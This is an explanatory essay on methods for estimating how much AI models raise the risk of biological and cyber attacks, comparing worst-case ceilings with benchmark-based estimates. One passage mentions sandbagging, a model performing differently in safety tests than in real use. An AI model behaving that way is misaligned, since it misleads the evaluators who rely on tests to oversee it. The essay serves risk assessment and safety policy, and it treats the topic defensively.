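# Estimating AI-assisted attack risk from a worst-case ceiling

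## What uplift is and two ways to estimate the risk it brings

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain laboratory science, write software and answer follow-up questions. The same abilities could help someone prepare a biological attack or break into a computer network. AI developers and governments want to know how much help AI could give an attacker, because they have to decide which systems to release and with what safeguards. There is little direct evidence, since the most serious attacks are rare and nobody can run a realistic experiment on one. Assessors therefore have to estimate. Some start with the most help an AI system could give, then lower that figure to account for the obstacles an attacker would still face. Others start with the system's test results and build up a risk estimate from them.

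Both methods estimate uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI compared with the same attacker without it. As a harmless example, suppose an amateur wants to repair a broken engine, which means finding the fault, getting the right part and fitting it. Working alone, the amateur finds the fault one time in five. After finding it, the amateur gets the part half the time, and then fits it properly one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1% chance of a working engine. This is the baseline, the level of success without the help being assessed. If an adviser on the phone can always identify the fault but can't help with getting or fitting the part, the chance rises to 5%.

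In a security assessment the amateur's place belongs to the threat actor, the person or group who might carry out an attack. Assessors have to specify that actor's skills and resources, because the same adviser is worth very different amounts to different people. A retired mechanic with a full workshop, who happens not to know this make of engine, gets far more out of the phone call:

| | Finds the fault | Gets the part | Fits the part | Working engine |
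|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur alone | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Amateur with adviser | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Mechanic alone | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Mechanic with adviser | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A bottleneck is a step or resource that limits the whole attempt even when other steps become easier. The amateur's bottleneck is fitting the part, so the amateur would stay at 10% even with a perfect diagnosis and free delivery of every part. The mechanic's bottleneck was diagnosis, which the adviser supplies.

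The baseline also depends on what other tools are available. If the amateur already owns a repair manual good enough to find the fault four times in five, the chance of success without the adviser is 4%, and the adviser adds only one percentage point. Marginal risk applies the same idea to attacks. It is the risk a system adds beyond that of tools already available. This is a sensible measure for one product, but it can miss the risk that builds up over a series of products, because ten AI models could each add very little to the one before and together add a great deal.

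### Ratios and differences

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. The adviser raises the amateur's chance of repairing an engine from 1% to 5% and the mechanic's from 20% to 100%. Both chances increase fivefold, but over a hundred broken engines the amateur's 4-point gain means four extra repairs, while the mechanic's 80-point gain means eighty.

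The arithmetic behind this is short. Call the chances of the three steps a, b and c, so that overall success is a × b × c, and let the adviser raise a to A. The ratio is A/a, because b and c cancel. The difference is (A − a) × b × c, in which they don't. So a ratio can describe how much AI changed one step while leaving out everything else that stands in the way, and a difference keeps the other barriers in the figure. (This holds so long as the help touches only the one step.)

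Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, which limits both measures. Someone who starts at 20% can see at most a fivefold uplift, and a hundredfold uplift is possible only from a starting chance of 1% or less. Very large ratios therefore tend to occur among people who were nearly certain to fail. If someone's chance rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it has grown a hundredfold but increased by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does.

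### The risk equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put those considerations together in a form that risk analysts use across many industries:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per success

If the damage from a successful attack can vary, expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over outcomes. Murray and colleagues also split the first term into the number of threat actors and the number of attempts each one makes in a year.

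AI could change any of these. People who would once have given up for lack of skill might try, which would raise the number of actors. Automation makes repeated attempts easier, which matters more for computer intrusions than for anything that needs a laboratory. Good advice raises the chance of success, and expert-level design help could raise the damage. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, which lowers the attacker's chance of success.

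Because the terms multiply, expected harm would rise sixteenfold if an AI system doubled the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the success rate and the damage. An uplift trial, an experiment that compares people with and without AI on the same tasks, would typically detect only the doubling in success rate. If only the success rate changes, the extra harm equals the total number of attempts × the *difference* in success rate × the harm per successful attempt. Calculating that difference from the ratio of success rates also requires the baseline rate.

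### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds rather than on this equation. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of its main risk areas. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits not to deploy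 a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, is a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". It covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". At that level, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include security controls and automated filters on the model's use. It also recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause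 catastrophe. A separate threshold covers novel weapons. It assumes the threat actor is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the test is whether the model could replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

The two companies' lower thresholds are similar but differ in ways that could matter. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Deployment adds steps that can fail, so a model could in principle cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI also names a baseline year. Anthropic names none for its lower threshold, and for its higher one it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example. A fixed year has the advantage of keeping the baseline from rising as each new model becomes one of the "tools already available".

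OpenAI does give marginal risk a limited role elsewhere in its framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Neither company gives a number. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could describe a rise from 1% to 5%, or only one from 20% to 100%, and two careful assessors could disagree about which. Murray and colleagues complain that predictions phrased this way are hard to prove wrong, and that company thresholds track what a model can do, which is the source of a risk rather than its size. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. The comparison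 is a little unfair to the developers, because aviation's number is based on decades of flight records, while Murray and colleagues concede that data on harm traceable to AI is scarce.

With so little data, developers have sometimes acted before they were sure a model was dangerous. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser and run code, it applied its High safeguards for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give the help in question. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Critical is a level above the High rating of its earlier models. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to revise the framework, so the April 2025 wording quoted above may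 soon change.

Lawmakers have begun to build on these company documents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assess and reduce systemic risks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), California's SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models before release, send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require disclosures, published risk-management documents and incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

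These rules may define catastrophe differently than the companies do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. An assessment that clears a model under one definition may not show whether it passes under the other.

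### Starting from the top or from the bottom

A ceiling is the most uplift, or the most harm, that an assessment allows for. An assessor who starts there assumes the attacker gets the best help AI could give, without testing how good the help really is. The assessor then lowers the estimate to account for the barriers that remain, such as materials, the chance of getting caught, and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how gained by doing and hard to pass on in writing. For the amateur with the engine, this means setting the chance of a correct diagnosis at 100% and multiplying by the known odds of getting and fitting the part, which gives 5%. The assessor needs to measure something, such as how good the adviser is, only if 5% is too high to tolerate. The method's weak point is the list of barriers, because AI might also lower some of them. For example, an adviser who could also coach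 the amateur through fitting the part would raise the chance of success above 5%.

This approach appears in several bodies of work, with no single founding paper, and developers use a version of it in their own procedures. A company that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability is reasoning from an upper bound. OpenAI does this more explicitly for "sandbagging", its term for a model performing differently in safety tests than it would in real conditions. One response OpenAI proposes is to use a conservative upper bound on the model's results.

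A bottom-up estimate starts from measured AI performance, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The assessor maps the scores to the steps of an attack, as the research organisation SaferAI does in its risk models, and combines them into a figure for the whole attack. The steps can come from an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps and alternatives that lead to it. In the engine example, the assessor would test the adviser on a hundred known faults. If the adviser named sixty of them, the assessor would use 60% instead of 100%, and the amateur's chance would be 3%.

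This estimate changes with the evidence, so a new model with better scores gets a different figure. But the 3% could be too high, because the test faults may have been tidier than real ones, or too low, because the testers may not have got the best out of the adviser. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and OpenAI treats any one-time attempt at it as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The 5% can only be too high, provided that the odds for parts and fitting are right and the adviser cannot improve them.

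## The case for starting from a worst-case ceiling

An assessor who starts from a ceiling knowingly accepts an estimate that is probably too high. This is justified because a claim of safety needs only an upper bound. If an attacker's chance of success with AI is at most 5%, and a government has decided that 5% is acceptable, nobody has to work out whether the true figure is 3% or 0.3%.

A bound also takes fewer facts than a best estimate. To find the amateur's actual chance of repairing the engine, an assessor needs a figure for each of the three steps, including how often the adviser finds the fault. For a ceiling, the assessor can leave any step at 100% until there is evidence for something lower:

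| What the assessor knows | Ceiling on the chance of a working engine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The amateur fits the part one time in ten | 10% |
| The amateur also gets the part only half the time | 5% |
| The adviser also finds only 60% of faults | 3% |

The 10% ceiling holds however good the adviser's diagnosis is and however easy the part is to buy, because the chance of completing every step can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one. An assessor who could tolerate 10% would stop there; otherwise, they would look for evidence on the supply of parts. Each barrier has its own evidence, so if someone later discredits the figure for parts, an assessor who had used it to lower the ceiling to 5% can go back to 10% without redoing the rest of the work.

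The first three rows also hold for a better adviser, provided it helps only with diagnosis. This is an advantage with AI because developers release new models every few months, and a bottom-up estimate needs new test results for each one.

Multiplying the success rates gives too low a ceiling if people who get past one barrier are more likely to get past the others. Suppose half of amateurs can get a part, one in ten can fit it, and everyone who can fit it can also get it. Then 10% of amateurs succeed, but multiplying 50% by 10% gives a ceiling of 5%. To avoid this error, the assessor has to measure the success rate at each barrier among people who have already got past the earlier ones.

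Stopping also requires a tolerable level of risk to compare the ceiling with, but the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds don't include a number. A low ceiling shows that the risk is low, but a high one may just mean that nobody has looked at the barriers yet.

### Two studies of reactor accidents

The nuclear industry took eighteen years to go from a worst case to a full set of probabilities. In 1957 the US Congress was preparing a law to compensate the public after a reactor accident, and wanted an upper limit on the damage. Brookhaven National Laboratory supplied one in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. The laboratory's researchers calculated the effects of the worst possible accident at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. In the scenario, as Wellock (2021) describes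 it in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the reactor suddenly loses its coolant, and then the emergency cooling and the containment building both fail. The researchers estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

To estimate the damage from a worst-case accident, the researchers had to know what a reactor contains and how far those contents could spread. They didn't need to know how often reactors fail, which would have been hard to estimate because no commercial nuclear plant was running yet. The commission polled experts, who put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

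Later work showed that the probability was much harder to estimate than the worst case. When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, the worst case was fairly easy to revise. Reactors had grown, so the estimated toll rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. For the probability, one contractor used the few operating records available and could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years. A second attempt, which combined failure data with judgement, put the figure between once in 100 million years and once in 10 quadrillion years. Wellock reports that the regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

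The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, produced the first usable probabilities for reactor accidents. It took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. The team traced thousands of possible accident sequences and combined failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that the most likely core melt would kill nobody. They put the probability of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million, and that of the largest accident in the study, which would kill 3,300 people, at about one in a billion.

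That is almost the same death toll as in WASH-740. The match is partly a coincidence, since the later team modelled bigger reactors and allowed for evacuation. But people who had read WASH-740 already knew that a reactor accident could kill thousands, and the three years of work on WASH-1400 gave them an idea of how unlikely this was.

Estimating probabilities also revealed risks that a worst-case analysis could not have. Officials had long assumed that a core melt was a one-in-a-million event, but the new estimate was around fifty times higher. Wellock explains that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. Designers had concentrated on dramatic ruptures. An assessor who studies only the worst accident can miss the most likely causes of a serious one, and this is the best argument in the nuclear record for doing more than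 setting a ceiling.

The study gave a margin of error of a factor of five either way on its probabilities, but critics disputed its data and calculations, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its own report. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the study's predictions with operating experience, reports that a review committee thought the error bounds "greatly understated", while the Electric Power Research Institute thought them perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly. Specialists disagreed this much even with hundreds of reactor-years of operation to draw on, so people who assess AI-assisted attacks should expect to do no better. They are closer to the position of reactor analysts in 1957, when the possible damage was easier to estimate than its probability.

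### Screening chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same idea routine. Under its *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), assessors make preliminary "bounding estimates" before refining the figures. A bounding estimate is deliberately higher than the exposure of the most exposed person in the population. If exposure at that level would be harmless, the assessor can drop the chemical or that route of exposure. Otherwise, the assessor has learned only that the question needs more work.

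EPA's screening of hazardous air pollutants is one example, described in a 2004 staff paper in which the agency defended its methods against critics. EPA starts by assuming that the most exposed person breathes the pollutants for 70 years. Few people spend a lifetime at the most exposed spot near a factory, but if 70 years of exposure would be safe, the agency doesn't need to find out how long residents actually stay.

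EPA guidance forbids assessors to label a bounding estimate or a worst case as "high end", a term for estimates that describe people above roughly the 90th percentile of the real distribution. The same distinction is worth making for AI, because a reader who sees only the number can't tell which kind of estimate it is. A high-end estimate would describe an unusually capable attacker of a kind that exists, whereas a ceiling may describe nobody.

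Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, arranged practices like these into six levels of sophistication, numbered from zero:

- Level 0: identify the hazard.
- Level 1: work out the worst case.
- Level 2: replace the worst case with a plausible upper bound.
- Level 3: make a best estimate.
- Level 4: calculate a probability for every size of loss.
- Level 5: also show how uncertain those probabilities are.

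WASH-740 is a level 1 analysis, and EPA's high-end estimates are at about level 2. WASH-1400 reached level 4, and its error margins took it partway to level 5. A bottom-up estimate that ends in a single figure, like the 3% for the engine, is a level 3 analysis, however many test results went into it. Each level takes more effort than the one below, so the case for ceilings is also a case for beginning at level 1 and moving up only while the extra information could still change the decision.

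### The model as an expert adviser

In AI, the closest equivalent to WASH-740's worst accident is a hypothetical model that can stand in for a human expert. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 had helped develop the idea that AI companies should commit in advance to safeguards at set levels of capability, published two papers on it in 2024 with the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The September paper discusses whether a model could act as "a virtual substitute for an expert adviser" on chemical or biological weapons. In December, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) extended this to other kinds of expert. He asked what risks would follow if a model matched a human expert of some particular type and anyone could copy it and distribute it to many users.

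This replaces a question nobody can answer (how good will the next model be?) with one specialists can at least discuss, because they know what a good adviser can and can't do for a beginner. It also helps identify the barriers an attacker would still face. Karnofsky imagines the AI as a remote worker who can talk, plan, write code and use the internet, but who can't do jobs that depend on physical presence or personal relationships, so any such job the attack requires is a possible bottleneck.

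Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The danger point comes when good advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. To study the question before any model can give advice that good, Karnofsky suggests setting volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and letting half of them message a human expert, who stands in for the future AI. If the advised group did no better, lack of advice would not be the bottleneck, and a better model would matter less than people feared.

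However, an expert adviser is a ceiling only while no model is better than an expert, and that has held less well since 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a virology troubleshooting test on which its Claude models went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. An assessor who wants a safe upper bound today would have to imagine something more like a team of specialists working around the clock. Karnofsky allowed for this in cybersecurity, where one proposed danger point is a model that finds software flaws far faster than people can.

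Karnofsky's advice on testing also follows the logic of upper bounds. A model that fails at something easier than the dangerous task presumably can't do the dangerous task, so tests that are easy to run can clear a weak model. Better models will pass these tests, but passing proves very little. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes even that, no remaining practical test could clear it, and the developer should arguably assume that the danger may well be real.

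Anthropic faced such a decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for any model that reached a threshold much like its current one for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it applied the protections without having determined that Opus 4 required them. It kept the option of removing them if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

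This was only half of the ceiling method. Anthropic began with test scores, as in a bottom-up estimate, and assumed the worst once the scores were no longer reassuring. It then acted on what the model might be able to do, without first estimating how much risk the remaining barriers would leave. Karnofsky leaves out much the same step. The December paper acknowledges that "no AI risk is only about AI" and that tight controls on materials might defeat even a well-advised attacker, but neither paper quantifies how much such controls would help.

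Stopping the analysis early was defensible for Anthropic because the precaution had limited drawbacks. The main new safeguard was a set of automated filters that block a narrow range of harmful material. The filters sometimes stop legitimate requests and use a moderate amount of extra computing power, but Anthropic can exempt vetted researchers from some of them. If the only available response had been to shelve the model, being unable to rule out the risk would have been a weak reason to do so, and Anthropic would have needed to know much more about the barriers.

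Anthropic has also tried to estimate this ceiling. In several trials, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, to bring the results closer to the model's maximum ability. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. But these were written plans, and Anthropic acknowledges that a real attempt would also depend on materials, tacit knowledge and persistence. OpenAI has gone further in seeking the ceiling by training a model to be as dangerous as possible to test it.

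### What can go wrong with worst cases

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in a 2010 essay that worst-case thinking replaces risk analysis with imagination. Someone can always think of a worse scenario, and a person who attends only to the extreme outcome can't weigh its probability against the cost of preventing it. With AI it is easy to keep escalating, from one expert adviser to a team of advisers, then to an unknown weapon, then to a thousand attackers at once. The sociologist Lee Clarke had defended worst-case thinking a few years earlier in the book *Worst Cases*, arguing that organisations use low probabilities as an excuse not to prepare for disasters that are entirely possible. Clarke is persuasive that such disasters deserve study, which is compatible with Schneier's persuasive point that their probability should affect how much is then spent on them.

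In nuclear security, the regulator sets the missing stopping point. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. Stronger attackers, such as the armed forces of an enemy state, are the government's responsibility. AI developers do something similar when they specify a person with a basic technical background. A ceiling set this way holds only for the specified attacker.

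A fixed worst case can also draw attention away from more important risks. Reactor safety used one called the "design basis accident", and in the 1960s engineers at General Electric argued that regulators' choice of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn serious. WASH-1400 later supported their argument, as did the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

A more technical objection is that cautious assumptions compound. Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate?* describes an estimate that multiplies six uncertain factors, including the quantity of a pollutant, the size of the population and the body's uptake. Critics of EPA argued that using the 95th percentile for two factors puts the product above the 99th percentile, and using it for three puts the product above the 99.9th.

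The arithmetic mostly supports them. If independent factors each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with equal spreads, multiplying the 95th percentiles of two factors gives the 99th percentile of their product, and multiplying three gives about the 99.8th. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its middle value, using the 95th percentile for three factors gives 1,000 times the middle estimate, while the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times the middle estimate. With six factors, the multiples are a million and about 280.

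EPA replied that it generally combines some upper-end values with some middle ones, and that its programmes typically report a central estimate as well. It also cited a 1994 review by the National Research Council, which found little evidence that its estimates were much higher than was reasonably prudent. But the agency conceded that its published assessments did not always state the range of risk explicitly.

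For AI, the remedy is to make only one cautious assumption. In the engine example, only the adviser's skill is set to its maximum and the other figures come from evidence, so cautious assumptions don't compound. The estimate would be misleading if an assessor also chose high values for the number of attackers, their access to materials and the damage from each success, and then presented the product as a realistic risk.

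Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser were more worried about priorities. In their 1980s article "The Perils of Prudence", they argued that cautious estimates push regulators towards the hazards they understand least. Suppose a health agency can afford to tackle only one of two hazards. Decades of records show that one kills between 90 and 110 people a year. The other is new and might kill anywhere from none to 1,000 a year, with an expected toll of 20. If the agency ranks them by their ceilings, it will spend its money on the new hazard and save, on average, 80 fewer people a year than it could have.

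The same could happen with AI. Karnofsky considers trillions of dollars in damage plausible for a biological attack, by comparison with COVID-19, and tens of billions a year plausible if serious cyberattacks became far more common. Ranking the two by these figures would put biology first regardless of the probabilities. Biology may well deserve to come first, but we can't establish that from the ceilings alone. Ceilings are useful for ruling out hazards, but ranking the remaining ones requires more refined estimates.

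Another objection is that a ceiling that always alarms people is useless to a decision-maker. WASH-740 is the obvious example. Although the Atomic Energy Commission put the words "theoretically possible but highly improbable" in the study's subtitle, Time magazine judged in the mid-1970s that the estimated death toll had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any argument from the industry's critics. Congress also did not use the worst-case estimate as a guide to how much compensation to provide. The law it passed in 1957 capped liability for an accident at $560 million, about a twelfth of the worst-case property damage.

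The usual reply is that a ceiling is a first screen, and that an assessor who finds it too high should go on to examine the barriers. Some models do pass the screen. In the same round of testing that left Anthropic unsure about Opus 4, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also improved but did not come near the threshold, and the company released it without ASL-3. Fewer models will pass as they get stronger, though, and Karnofsky expects that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. The reply then depends on the evidence about barriers, some of which is thin. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study of basic laboratory work with eight people, some using Claude and the rest only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier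 than many had supposed.

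## The case for building up from benchmarks

A ceiling is the same for a weak AI model as for a strong one. That saves work, but a developer can't use it to work out how much risk a new model adds or how much a safeguard removes. People who build estimates up from test results want a figure they can use to measure both.

Capability thresholds don't measure risk, so they can't show whether a developer's safeguards are enough. That requires estimating the harm with and without the safeguards. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss abilities that each look tolerable but are dangerous together. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI would like to be able to state, with 90% confidence, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare this estimate with a legal limit, a critic could dispute a specific number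 in the calculation, and SaferAI could update the estimate when better evidence came in.

### From a test score to a probability

SaferAI first tried the central step on a small scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists about one stage of an attack on a large company, when a criminal group has to produce working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this stage without AI. The specialists then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition puzzles that records the fastest human team's time on each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five tasks. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI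 model could solve.

The specialists put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. They worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three people who answered in one group settled on 55–60%, while the two who answered in the other settled on 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that good would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks are much messier than competition puzzles, and that few people know how to get the best out of a model.

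Both groups had seen the same information about the tasks and disagreed about what it meant, so Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help. The sample was also tiny, with only seven people answering every question, and the researchers had to discard answers from two who had misread the question. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

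An assessor working from a ceiling would have set this stage to 100% without consulting specialists. The specialists' estimate of 40–65% is lower by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, which is a modest improvement for a single stage. The improvement grows with the number of stages. Three stages at 65% give 27% for the whole attack, and three at 40% give about 6%, while the ceiling estimate stays at 100%.

### SaferAI's six steps

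The full method, which SaferAI published in December 2025, extends this exercise to a whole attack. The first step is to choose scenarios. For cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios, then kept a few that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.

Next they break each scenario into the terms of the risk equation, with a separate probability for each stage of the attack. Choosing how finely to divide the stages is hard. An expert asked about a very broad stage has to consider many things at once. But a very detailed model will leave out some routes that an experienced person would have allowed for intuitively, and two experts may picture different mechanisms when answering the same narrow question.

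The third step is to estimate the baseline from incident statistics and past cases, then have a specialist review the estimate. To test whether reviewers were checking the numbers, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it out. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

Fourth, they choose "key risk indicators", which are measurements of an AI system used as indirect evidence for the numbers in the risk model. Uplift trials and incident reports could both be indicators. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on the next AI model, while an uplift trial's result applies only to the model tested. A suitable benchmark must be relevant and well regarded, with tasks that can be ordered by difficulty, and the best models must still be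 some way from solving it.

The fifth step turns scores into risk estimates through structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting judgements when data is scarce. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers individually. They don't have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically. The nuclear industry uses this kind of elicitation for failures too rare to count.

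Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, with likelier values coming up more often. It multiplies the values together, records the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The results show how likely each level of annual damage is, given what the experts believe. This avoids the compounding that critics of EPA complained about, because the computer rarely picks a high value for every factor in the same round.

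That holds only if the factors are independent, and in crime they often aren't. More people will attempt an attack if it is more likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link. Leaving it out makes the estimate too low, because the years with the most attempts would also be the years with the highest success rates.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They considered two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report them.

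This took considerable human effort. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, each specialist had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They had to give a range and reasons for each of these 50 estimates, then review them after the discussion.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by instructing an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security professionals. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

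The researchers then compared three situations: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the late-2025 AI than without useful AI. The largest relative increase was in the amateur email fraud scenario. The estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical model. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single term in the risk equation accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

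In the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm came out below the baseline. The simulated experts attributed part of this to the AI tools of the time, which they said could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of it seems to be an artifact of how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $10 million, with a range of $2 million to $78 million. SaferAI's formula for the average adds the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then divides by six, which gives $20 million. If a simulated expert keeps the $10 million but narrows the range to between $5 million and $15 million, the average falls to $10 million. Expected harm has halved, though the expert never suggested that AI would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts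 often narrowed ranges in this way.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated estimates for the other eight. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so in some comparisons the human experts expected more than ten times the increase in total risk that the simulated experts did. If the humans are right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be much too low. SaferAI presents the results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, particularly for the seven scenarios where risk rose even though the simulated experts tended to estimate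 low.

### Why experts disagree about quantities

The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their quantity estimates spread further apart, while their probability estimates stayed about as close together.

A probability can't exceed one, which limits how far two experts' estimates can differ. If a stage already succeeds half the time, no expert can predict that a model will more than double that rate. Nothing similar limits estimates of the number of attackers. One expert might think that a very capable model would bring in 20% more criminals, and another that it would bring in twenty times as many. Murray and colleagues point out that this limit could fully explain why experts agree more closely on probabilities than on the number of attackers. The closer agreement therefore doesn't show that they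 know more about probabilities.

A disagreement about quantities produces an equally large disagreement about expected harm. If two experts differ tenfold on the number of attackers and agree on everything else, their estimates of annual damage also differ tenfold.

This is a problem for ceilings too. An assessor who knows nothing about a stage can set its probability to 100% and be sure of not underestimating it, but there is no equivalent maximum for how many people might try or how often. A ceiling on the success rate of one attempt is therefore much easier to defend than a ceiling on harm per year, which requires a judgement about attackers like the one SaferAI's experts made.

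Some of the individual answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly did. With nine experts, a few answers like these can change the result.

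### Measuring cost instead of probability

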